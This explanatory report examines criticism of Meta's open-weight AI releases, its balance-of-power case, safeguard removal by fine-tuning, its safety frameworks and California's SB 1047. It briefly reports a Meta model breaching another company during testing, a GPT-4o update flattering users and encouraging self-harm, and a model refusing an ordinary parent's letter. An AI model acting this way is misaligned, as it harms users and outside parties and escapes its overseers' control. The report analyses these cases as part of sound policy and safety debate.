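# Safety researchers' criticism of Meta's open-weights advocacy, and Meta's replies

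## Meta's open-weight releases and its case for them

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has published the weights of AI models for anyone to download since 2023, and it has lobbied and campaigned to keep such releases possible. Some AI safety researchers and campaigners think the practice has already caused some harm and will become dangerous as models improve.

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training adjusts billions of them, little by little, until the model's output is good. The finished weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who has it can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. Meta's early models were open-weight. Kahn (2026) explained in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that people could download them for free, run them on their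 own equipment and change them at will.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an app, a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The provider can patch or withdraw the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their best models this way. Time, writing about Meta's strategy in July 2024, noted that this lets them protect their intellectual property, see how customers use the model and shut out bad actors.

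Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters so that the model drafts new ones in the same style. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do this without permission, for good or bad purposes.

Meta calls its downloadable models "open source", and many people in software object. By the usual definition, an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. Llama, Meta's first family of models, came with usage restrictions, and Meta did not publish the training data. The newest large release has more conditions, which Lambert (2026) lists in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy the model in products,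 and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert says the use policy alone makes the release "extremely not open-source" by the open-source community's standards. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for every downloadable model Meta has released.

### From LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

Meta announced the first model, LLaMA, in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to the public and allowed commercial use. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 and presented the largest version as the first open model at the frontier, meaning the highest level of general capability at the time.

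Reviewers panned Llama 4 when Meta released it in April 2025. According to Kahn, Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, then paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and put its head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg published a post about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every domain. He wrote that such systems would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be about to scale back its releases. She also recalled that he had already qualified his support for open releases a year earlier, when he told a podcast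 that a big enough jump in capability could make release unsafe.

The new unit released its first model, the closed Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kahn judged it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models because outsiders, apart from a few selected partners, could use it only inside Meta's own apps. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta began to do so on 10 August 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (in practice, another word for weights). Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that it runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card and carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard permissive licence without the conditions that Lambert criticises. Meta made it by distillation, which means that it learned from a larger model, Muse Spark. On the same day, Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight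 AI models* that Meta had promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would open that model's weights.

Meta released the large model on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as an 816-billion-parameter model built for programming and long autonomous tasks. Lambert agrees that it leads the American open-weight models by a wide margin, but he ranks it behind two Chinese models released months earlier, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

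Three days earlier, Meta had launched stronger models without releasing their weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents these as its most capable models, available to customers through its API and coding product. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports Wang's explanation that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. So by late 2026 Meta was selling access to its best models and giving away a weaker one. Most of its arguments for openness predate this arrangement, and some don't fit it well.

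### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg made his fullest early case in an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", which came out with Llama 3.1. In it, he expected open models to cause less unintended harm than closed ones because more people can examine and improve them, and he pointed to open-source software, which has historically been more secure for that reason. The comparison is loose, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read several hundred billion weights that way. Outsiders have to probe the model's behaviour or study its internals with research tools that are still limited. The argument still has some merit, because they can do far more of this with the weights than without them.

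Zuckerberg accepted that bad actors would use open models too. He argued that governments and large institutions have more computing power, so they can check smaller actors as long as everyone has models of a similar generation. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied in Time that some large actors are themselves the threat, because authoritarian states would use models like Llama for their own ends. He added that cyberattacks and disinformation do the most harm in countries with young institutions and few resources. Those countries may lack the well-equipped institutions that Zuckerberg's argument relies on.

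Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. A world of closed models, he wrote, would leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal and then proposes "to just give it to them for free". This only partly answers Zuckerberg's argument. If a capable state will get the weights anyway, publishing them adds little risk from that state. It adds more risk from those who could never have stolen them, such as a small criminal group, and the espionage argument does not cover them.

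The rest of the letter gives Zuckerberg's business reasons. Apple limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a cut of its revenue, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's platform again. If Meta's models became the industry standard, he argued, Meta would benefit along with everyone who built on them. In a passage that Nolan quotes, he wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way releasing a model would undercut a closed provider's. He suggested that those providers' business model might partly explain their warnings about open models. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that skeptics thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free product.

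This part of the case is now the most outdated. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, charges subscriptions for its coding product and requires large companies to negotiate a licence before they build Muse Spark Open into what they sell. By Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning, this gives Meta the conflict of interest he saw in its rivals.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, was for years the loudest defender of openness inside the company. He argued that people would come to get most of what they read and learn through AI assistants, and that a handful of companies should not control all of those assistants. He also thought fears of human extinction were premature because, in his view, language models lacked basic parts of intelligence such as planning and a grasp of the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company. Zuckerberg repeats LeCun's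 worry about control throughout his later writing but has dropped the reassurance that the models are too weak to be dangerous, and his newer argument has to hold for very strong models.

### The balance-of-power argument

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg takes it for granted that people will be using superintelligence within a few years. His reasoning from there has three steps:

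1. People hold different values and would make different trade-offs. No technical solution can serve all of them at once, so any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'.
2. Safety therefore cannot come from perfecting one benevolent system. It has to come from a balance of power, as in democratic government, where people and institutions with competing interests hold each other in check.
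3. A balance needs many parties. As many people and businesses as possible should have superintelligent agents that pursue their owners' goals and compete with one another.

Much of Meta's case relies on two thought experiments. In the first, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often buy better counsel. In the second, a person who alone had a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to harden every system. Criminals would have these tools too, but Zuckerberg argues that police forces and armies will have more computing power, so they will get more intelligence out of the same models, and in some cases they will have better models. In an interview with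 Mike Allen for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he described himself as "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people raise.

The first step of the argument is persuasive for contested questions. Zuckerberg's example is a model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical, and a parent might reasonably object to an AI company settling that question. The step has much less bearing on the disasters that worry safety researchers, such as an engineered pandemic, because hardly anyone's values favour them. Even if no single party in control of powerful AI could satisfy everyone, it does not follow that many parties with powerful AI would keep the peace.

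Zuckerberg also treats the choice as one between concentrated and dispersed superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, wants neither. In a statement to Chan and Ortutay (*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026), he called on governments to pause advanced AI development and steer the field towards tools that people can control. He doubted that Meta, or anyone, could control something far smarter and faster than people, and he had a recent example. Five days before the essay appeared, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company during a security test, which it attributed to an outside evaluator's configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The episode bears on the third step of the argument, because agents balance each other only if each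 one does what its owner wants. It is not evidence about downloadable weights, since it happened in a test that Meta had commissioned.

Zuckerberg's answer to the control problem is partly a matter of definition. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it serves their interests, so once billions of people rely on such agents, the alignment problem will have been solved. But wide adoption is weaker evidence of alignment than he suggests, because people adopt products that behave well in ordinary use, and the worry is about rare failures, or about behaviour that changes once a system is much more capable.

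Zuckerberg also concedes in the essay that an AI that improves itself could in theory get 100 times or more intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. With a hundredfold advantage, a system holding 1 per cent of that power would have the equivalent of 100 units against everyone else's 99. His main remedy is for Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies to devote "the significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals, but on those numbers a majority would not be enough. The balance could survive if several labs reached self-improvement together, as he suggests, or if the improvements spread quickly to everybody else. He says that the industry copies innovations within months, but also that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable".

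### Attack and defence

The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides, a judge and fixed rules, and each side can answer a better argument from the other on the spot. Elsewhere, whether more capability on both sides leads to a fair result depends on how quickly and completely a defender can undo what an attacker does.

Cybersecurity is fairly similar to the courtroom, because attacker and defender search for the same flaws with the same tools. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it for good. The essay cites a recent case in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used widely available ones to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. But somebody has to install each repair, and old equipment in a small hospital or a town's waterworks may go unpatched for years. Zuckerberg seems to accept this for the near term, because he proposes that labs give the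 government early access to unfinished models so that it can harden critical systems. That would give defenders a head start rather than equal access. A lab can arrange a head start as easily before releasing a model's weights as before launching a hosted model, but once the weights are released, everyone gets the model at the same time.

This symmetry mostly does not hold in biology. Miotti told Time in 2024 that a virus can kill within days, whereas a treatment may take years to reach patients. Extra computing power helps defenders design a vaccine, but it does much less to shorten clinical trials, build factories or vaccinate people, and a vaccine cannot be delivered like a software update. Zuckerberg's own proposals for biology rely on controlling physical materials and approving cures faster, so even he does not expect computing power to be enough there.

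Miotti's other point, that attackers need to be lucky only once, depends on the number of attackers. If 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. One successful cyberattack usually does temporary harm to a single organisation, but one successful attack with a contagious pathogen could be catastrophic. The balance-of-power argument is therefore reasonable for much of cybersecurity but weak for biology, and a general-purpose model provides both kinds of capability.

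### Whether wide access needs open weights

Even if Zuckerberg is right that capability should spread as widely as possible, it does not follow that Meta should publish weights. Most of what Meta promises in the essay (a personal agent for everyone, a tutor, free versions within reach of billions of people) is a hosted service, and a free hosted model reaches far more people than a download does. For running Muse Spark Open at home, Meta recommends two Apple M5 Ultra Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which few households have. Muse Glimmer is an exception because an ordinary gaming computer can run it, but it is a much smaller model.

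Open weights give people independence from the provider, which a free hosted model cannot. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the day of its release, so no single company could set the price or the rules. A firm can keep its data on its own machines, and a researcher can repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same model. If Meta loses interest, users still have the models they downloaded. This independence may be the best argument for open weights on Zuckerberg's own premises, because a superintelligence that billions of people could use only through Meta would leave Meta with a great deal of power.

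Matt Lane, senior policy counsel at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, holds a similar view. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, and that shared access helps protect things like voting and benefits systems when AI can hack them. But he said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if all of it were fully open, and that open-source AI needs support from beyond such corporate interests. Nolan similarly reads the August releases as a possible attempt to regain momentum against OpenAI and Anthropic and to give Meta a political argument for government support.

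A selfish motive does not make an argument wrong, but it matters to anyone who plans to rely on Meta's openness, because Meta can stop releasing open weights when its interests change, and in April 2026 it stopped for four months. Wang's reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, security and performance, may well be sincere, but a company with a product to sell would also have a commercial reason to keep it closed, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to the decision. Meta cannot take back the models it has already released. That permanence is the whole value of open weights for Lane's purposes and the safety researchers' main objection to them.

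## Whether released weights can be recalled or kept safe

Safety researchers argue that nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. They make a separate claim that the safeguards a developer builds into a model do not last once someone else holds the weights. Better training methods might one day make safeguards durable, but developers still could not recall downloaded copies.

### A flaw found a month after release

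If testers discover after launch that a hosted model gives real help with something dangerous, the provider can replace it for everyone at once and close the accounts of people who exploited the flaw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

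The developer of a downloadable model can take down its own copy, publish a corrected one and ask everybody to switch. Careful users will switch, but anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old file, which works as well as before. To recall Muse Spark Open, Meta would need the cooperation of four download services and the seven companies that offered the model through their own APIs, and it still couldn't reach private copies. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from the main services can make it much harder to get, so a takedown has some value against casual misuse. But they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from one site.

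After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights, but copies kept circulating. That June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the leak and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment. As an example of the danger, they said ChatGPT had refused to write a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, while LLaMA had written it. The example is weak, since a swindler can write that note without help. Their more lasting point was that companies can update and control centralised models more effectively than released ones when abuse appears.

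In September 2023 the campaigner Holly Elmore led a small protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against "irreversible proliferation". Meta had by then released Llama 2 on purpose, so the complaint had shifted from a leak to Meta's policy. Elmore went on to run PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI altogether. Critics with that view would also object to Muse Wonder, although its weights are secret.

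Other critics object to open release only above some level of danger. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Seger also wrote the 2026 paper with 21 others, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Hugging Face. They set out 16 unsolved technical problems but do not ask for a ban, and they credit open weights with spreading power and making independent research possible.

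Developers of open models accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains how the American company decided to publish its own models, calls release irreversible. Meta also seems to accept some limit on what should be released, since Kitson reported that Wang gave security as one reason for keeping its most advanced technology closed. Critics and developers still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before releasing it is unacceptable, and about how to measure that danger.

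### Safeguards in a user's hands

Providers of hosted models filter what users ask and what the model answers, monitor use for suspicious patterns over weeks or months, and use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are released, the provider can't monitor the copies other people run. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but users decide whether to run them. Only the safety training comes with every copy, because it is part of the weights, and people have repeatedly removed it from open models at little cost.

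Casper and colleagues expect safeguards to remain removable to some degree. With enough data and further training, they write, someone can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the job sufficiently onerous. A safeguard that takes a lot of money and skill to remove would still stop many of the people who worry safety researchers most, lone amateurs, who often lack the other options that a well-equipped state laboratory has.

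One way to make released weights harder to misuse is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and a small model then classified them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

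The team then attacked its own models by training them further on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and 300 million tokens, or word fragments. That was more than ten times better than earlier defences, which developers apply after the main training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering probably resists attack better because ordinary safety training suppresses information the model has already learned, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

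The result is encouraging, but it leaves a lot unsolved:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. Muse Spark Open can take in a million tokens at once, the length of several long books, and Meta built it for long tasks with tools.
- Muse Spark Open has about 118 times as many parameters as the models in the study. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.
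- OpenAI researchers found that one version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter.
- Filtering suits whole fields of science better than it suits attitudes, such as a willingness to obey harmful requests. It may be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, which a company competing on performance may not accept. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering among the company's protections but does not describe what Meta removes or how well the resulting gap in a model's knowledge survives retraining.

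### Muse Spark, from "high risk" to a download

Meta had reason to be cautious about this family of models. Its April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the first Muse Spark as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that a public launch without safeguards would materially contribute to the kinds of attack it had modelled. After adding them, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

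Those safeguards were refusals, systems to detect and deter people who persistently tried to misuse the model, and long-term monitoring of potential attackers. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta hosts the model. The model refused 98.0 per cent of one set of biological requests and 99.4 per cent of one set about chemical agents, ahead of three leading rivals. But Meta measured both rates on the deployed system, not on the model alone. The April safety case therefore applied to a hosted product, and this alone would have been a good reason to keep the weights closed at that point.

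Meta then widened access in steps. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version, which outside developers could use through an API. The large download followed in October. Casper and colleagues recommend a similar order because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before giving up control.

Meta offered two main assurances for the October release. It said that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training because its weights would be open, and that the model had met the thresholds for release in Meta's safety framework. In the announcement, Meta did not explain what became of the "high risk" finding or mention testing the model after hostile fine-tuning. It referred readers to the model card, a technical summary published with the weights, for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The provider of a hosted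 model can still act on what outsiders find in a late report, but Muse Spark Open's weights were already public.

OpenAI set a useful standard for testing open models in August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at harmful biological and cybersecurity tasks. These versions still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its own "high" level in both areas. They were slightly more capable in biology than existing open models but didn't advance the frontier much. Thinking Machines Lab also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study before releasing its Inkling models, and four outside organisations tested Inkling. When Meta writes of "strong safeguards", it is describing the model as released, but a determined attacker would use a modified version.

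Despite the size of Muse Spark Open, a small company or a criminal group could run it in an office, without a cloud provider that could notice. At one byte for each of its 816 billion parameters, the weights take up 816 GB. Two of the desktop machines that Meta recommends have a total of 1,024 GB of memory, which leaves 208 GB for everything else. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1,632 GB and would not fit. The model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token, so the computer reads about 42 GB per token. At the 1,200 GB a second that Meta gives for one machine, this allows up to about 29 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

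### Meta's rules for release

Meta has rewritten its safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. It published version 1.1 in February 2025 (Meta, 2025) and version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026.

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
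| Critical risk | Stop development if safeguards cannot reduce the risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |
| Outcomes covered | Those that nobody could bring about with existing tools | Those that nobody could bring about with existing tools, leaving general-purpose AI aside |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer |

The rule for high-risk models is nearly the same despite the change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", because Meta may still release them once it has reduced the risk. The rule for critical-risk models is looser than before. Meta tightened other parts of the framework by adding loss of control over AI as a risk category and promising to update a model's safety report when a closed model becomes open. It also removed a sentence about intending to keep releasing models openly.

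Under version 2, Meta rates a model's risk before applying safeguards, and a high rating requires tighter control of access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering. Publishing the weights lets anyone tamper with them, so the release of Muse Spark Open seems to conflict with this rule if the model was high-risk before safeguards, as the first Muse Spark was. Meta may have judged the later model less dangerous before safeguards, or changed the rule. It released the model under a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Outsiders can learn little from a statement that the model met the thresholds unless they know its rating before safeguards and whether Meta assumed the safeguards would last.

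In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg announced a further check, in which Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This improves on version 2, because the Chief AI Officer, Wang, also runs the unit that builds the models. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors, and a board that checks releases against set criteria will not catch dangers the criteria omit, such as what a model can do after retraining. Meta does not mention the board in its announcement of Muse Spark Open.

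### What Meta's release adds

Meta's best reply concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who warns of a danger to specify the threat, establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then show what risk open models add and how hard the added risk is to defend against. They found that most earlier misuse studies had skipped some of these steps. Bommasani and several of his co-authors later worked on the 2026 paper with Casper, so many safety researchers accept this standard.

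The standard does not always favour open release, because open weights have clearly added harm in at least one area. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military tool meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

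The first half of the answer shows how little a licence can do against a foreign army. The second half is plausible, because the researchers used a small model with 13 billion parameters and only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and there was no public evidence that ChatBIT gave China an ability it lacked. Chinese companies' own models have since overtaken Meta's open models. The case is good evidence that Meta cannot choose who uses its weights, but it does little to show that the release did much damage.

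The same reply is fairly strong for Muse Spark Open. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones until that week in October, and the top two were still ahead of Meta's afterwards. Someone who wanted a powerful model to misuse could already download a better one. Meta's figures from April also support the reply for biology. On tasks that represent the difficult stages of a biological attack, the first Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best of three unnamed open models scored 56.3. But on chemical threats, Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3.

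But a general ranking is not enough, because models that all count as capable can differ widely in dangerous abilities. In those figures, the other two open models scored 25.0 and 29.0 on the biological tasks and zero on the chemical ones. To settle the question for Muse Spark Open, someone would have to run the same dangerous-capability tests on it and its Chinese rivals, each after hostile fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab also warns that a model can add risk without being more capable if it is easier to customise or use. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop.

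Judging releases by marginal risk also creates a problem when every developer does it. If ten companies in turn each release a model that scores three points above the best open one on some dangerous task, each can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they have raised the level by 30 points. Meta seems to have guarded against this in version 2, which excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison when testing whether an outcome is new. Under that test, a developer can't justify a dangerous American model by pointing to a dangerous Chinese one.

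The reply also works only while someone else offers a stronger model that anyone can download. In the August essay, Zuckerberg writes that he wants American open models to become the best in the world. Meta could no longer make this reply if its own models reached that position.

### Adjusting after the first harm

In the essay, Zuckerberg argues for humility about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He adds that if "harmful examples" begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

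The history is somewhat reassuring, but it mostly concerns people who had the skill to do harm and didn't want to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill and had plenty of money. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, largely because it lacked expertise. A model that supplies expertise would make the next such group more likely to succeed.

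If a harmful example emerged, Meta could stop publishing new weights and ask the download services to remove the old ones. Governments could adopt Zuckerberg's proposals on physical materials and faster cures. These measures would help, but they would not disable the copies on private machines.

Meta might also learn of misuse late. The provider of a hosted model can see suspicious questions and failed attempts in its records and act before anyone is hurt. Nobody has such records for private copies, so the first misuse Meta hears about could be an attack that has already succeeded.

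## Whether Meta's lobbying weakened frontier AI rules

Nobody can recall released weights, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous release must act beforehand. Critics accuse Meta of helping to defeat or weaken laws that would let governments do so, though they usually accuse the technology industry as a whole. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Sunny Gandhi of the youth campaign group Encode Justice explained why companies opposed a Californian bill: "liability is alien to tech. That's what they're worried about." Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered a letter from Meta by warning that some in the sector were "opposed to any and all forms of AI regulation". After the governor vetoed the bill, Teri Olle, whose group had co-sponsored it, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation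 Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity" for responsible guardrails.

Testing the charge requires knowing what Meta wanted, what changed, and who else wanted the same thing. Critics usually have the most trouble with the last point, because Meta rarely lobbied alone. It also matters whether Meta objected to the treatment of open weights or to frontier rules in general, because its arguments for openness are no reason to oppose a rule that burdens hosted models just as much.

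### What SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the most important case. Its final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million. That computing threshold was about 2.6 times the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1, so the bill would have affected Meta's future models rather than that one.

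A developer of a covered model would have had these main duties:

- Before training, build the ability to shut the model down promptly, protect it against theft and tampering, and write a safety protocol.
- Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
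- Take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
- From January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. The limit rose to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

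The shutdown duty caused the most alarm among open-source developers. Developers cannot shut down copies they have released, so a duty to shut down every copy would have effectively banned releasing the weights of covered models. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators in April 2024 that the duty would impede open-source releases. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed exempting copies, modified or unmodified, that were outside the developer's control, and the committee assured users that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The final bill confined the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer", so the duty no longer prevented developers from releasing weights.

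Liability was a more serious problem. The duty of care still extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies and copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone who used more than that, at a cost above $10 million, became the responsible developer instead. The definition of a fine-tuned copy is clumsily worded, and on one reading it leaves out cheap fine-tuning. But the developer's tests had to address every kind of modification, including the removal of safeguards. Meta could not have used its licence to pass the liability on to users, because the bill voided such clauses.

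The committee doubted that a developer could vouch for so many altered versions. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that amount. Yet the bill would make the original developer responsible even for fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the computing power needed to reach its threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It kept the duty anyway and proposed letting regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

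Meta's objection is strongest here, but the bill did not hold developers responsible for everything people did with their models. It required only reasonable care. It excluded harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. A developer that tested its model with hostile fine-tuning and found little added danger would probably have had a good defence. The duty would have been hardest to meet for a model that could be cheaply modified to become very dangerous, which was the kind of release the bill was meant to prevent. Still, no court had yet decided what reasonable care means for weights that anyone can alter, so Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty was fair.

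### Meta's letter and the amendments

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", since the industry had no agreed benchmarks for the required safety tests.

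The second objection applies equally to hosted models. The tests were immature, but weeks earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Meta had joined other companies in promising to set thresholds for severe risks and test its models against them. Meta was willing to choose its own tests but didn't want California to judge whether they were good enough.

Sherman's letter also warned of harm to small businesses. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't cover startups". Its $100 million threshold did exempt them from its direct duties, but the bill could still have harmed them indirectly. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the worry that liability would discourage Meta and others from publishing weights, which many startups use because they cannot afford to train a model from scratch. The extent of the harm to startups would have depended largely on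 how Meta responded.

Wiener made his biggest concessions in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he removed the penalty for perjury, dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Anthropic had asked for changes in a letter on 23 July, and Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into account. Meta declined to discuss the amendments. A week earlier, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

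So Anthropic is the company with the best-documented influence on the text. The narrower shutdown duty, the change that helped open-weight developers most, matches an objection CalChamber made two months before Sherman wrote. The committee quoted CalChamber when it explained the change. Meta may have had more influence than this suggests, because companies also lobby through associations. Meta belongs to NetChoice, which published a joint letter urging a veto (NetChoice, 2024). Meta and IBM also launched the AI Alliance, which objected to "undue burdens" on open-source development. But outsiders cannot tell how much Meta shaped what these groups wrote.

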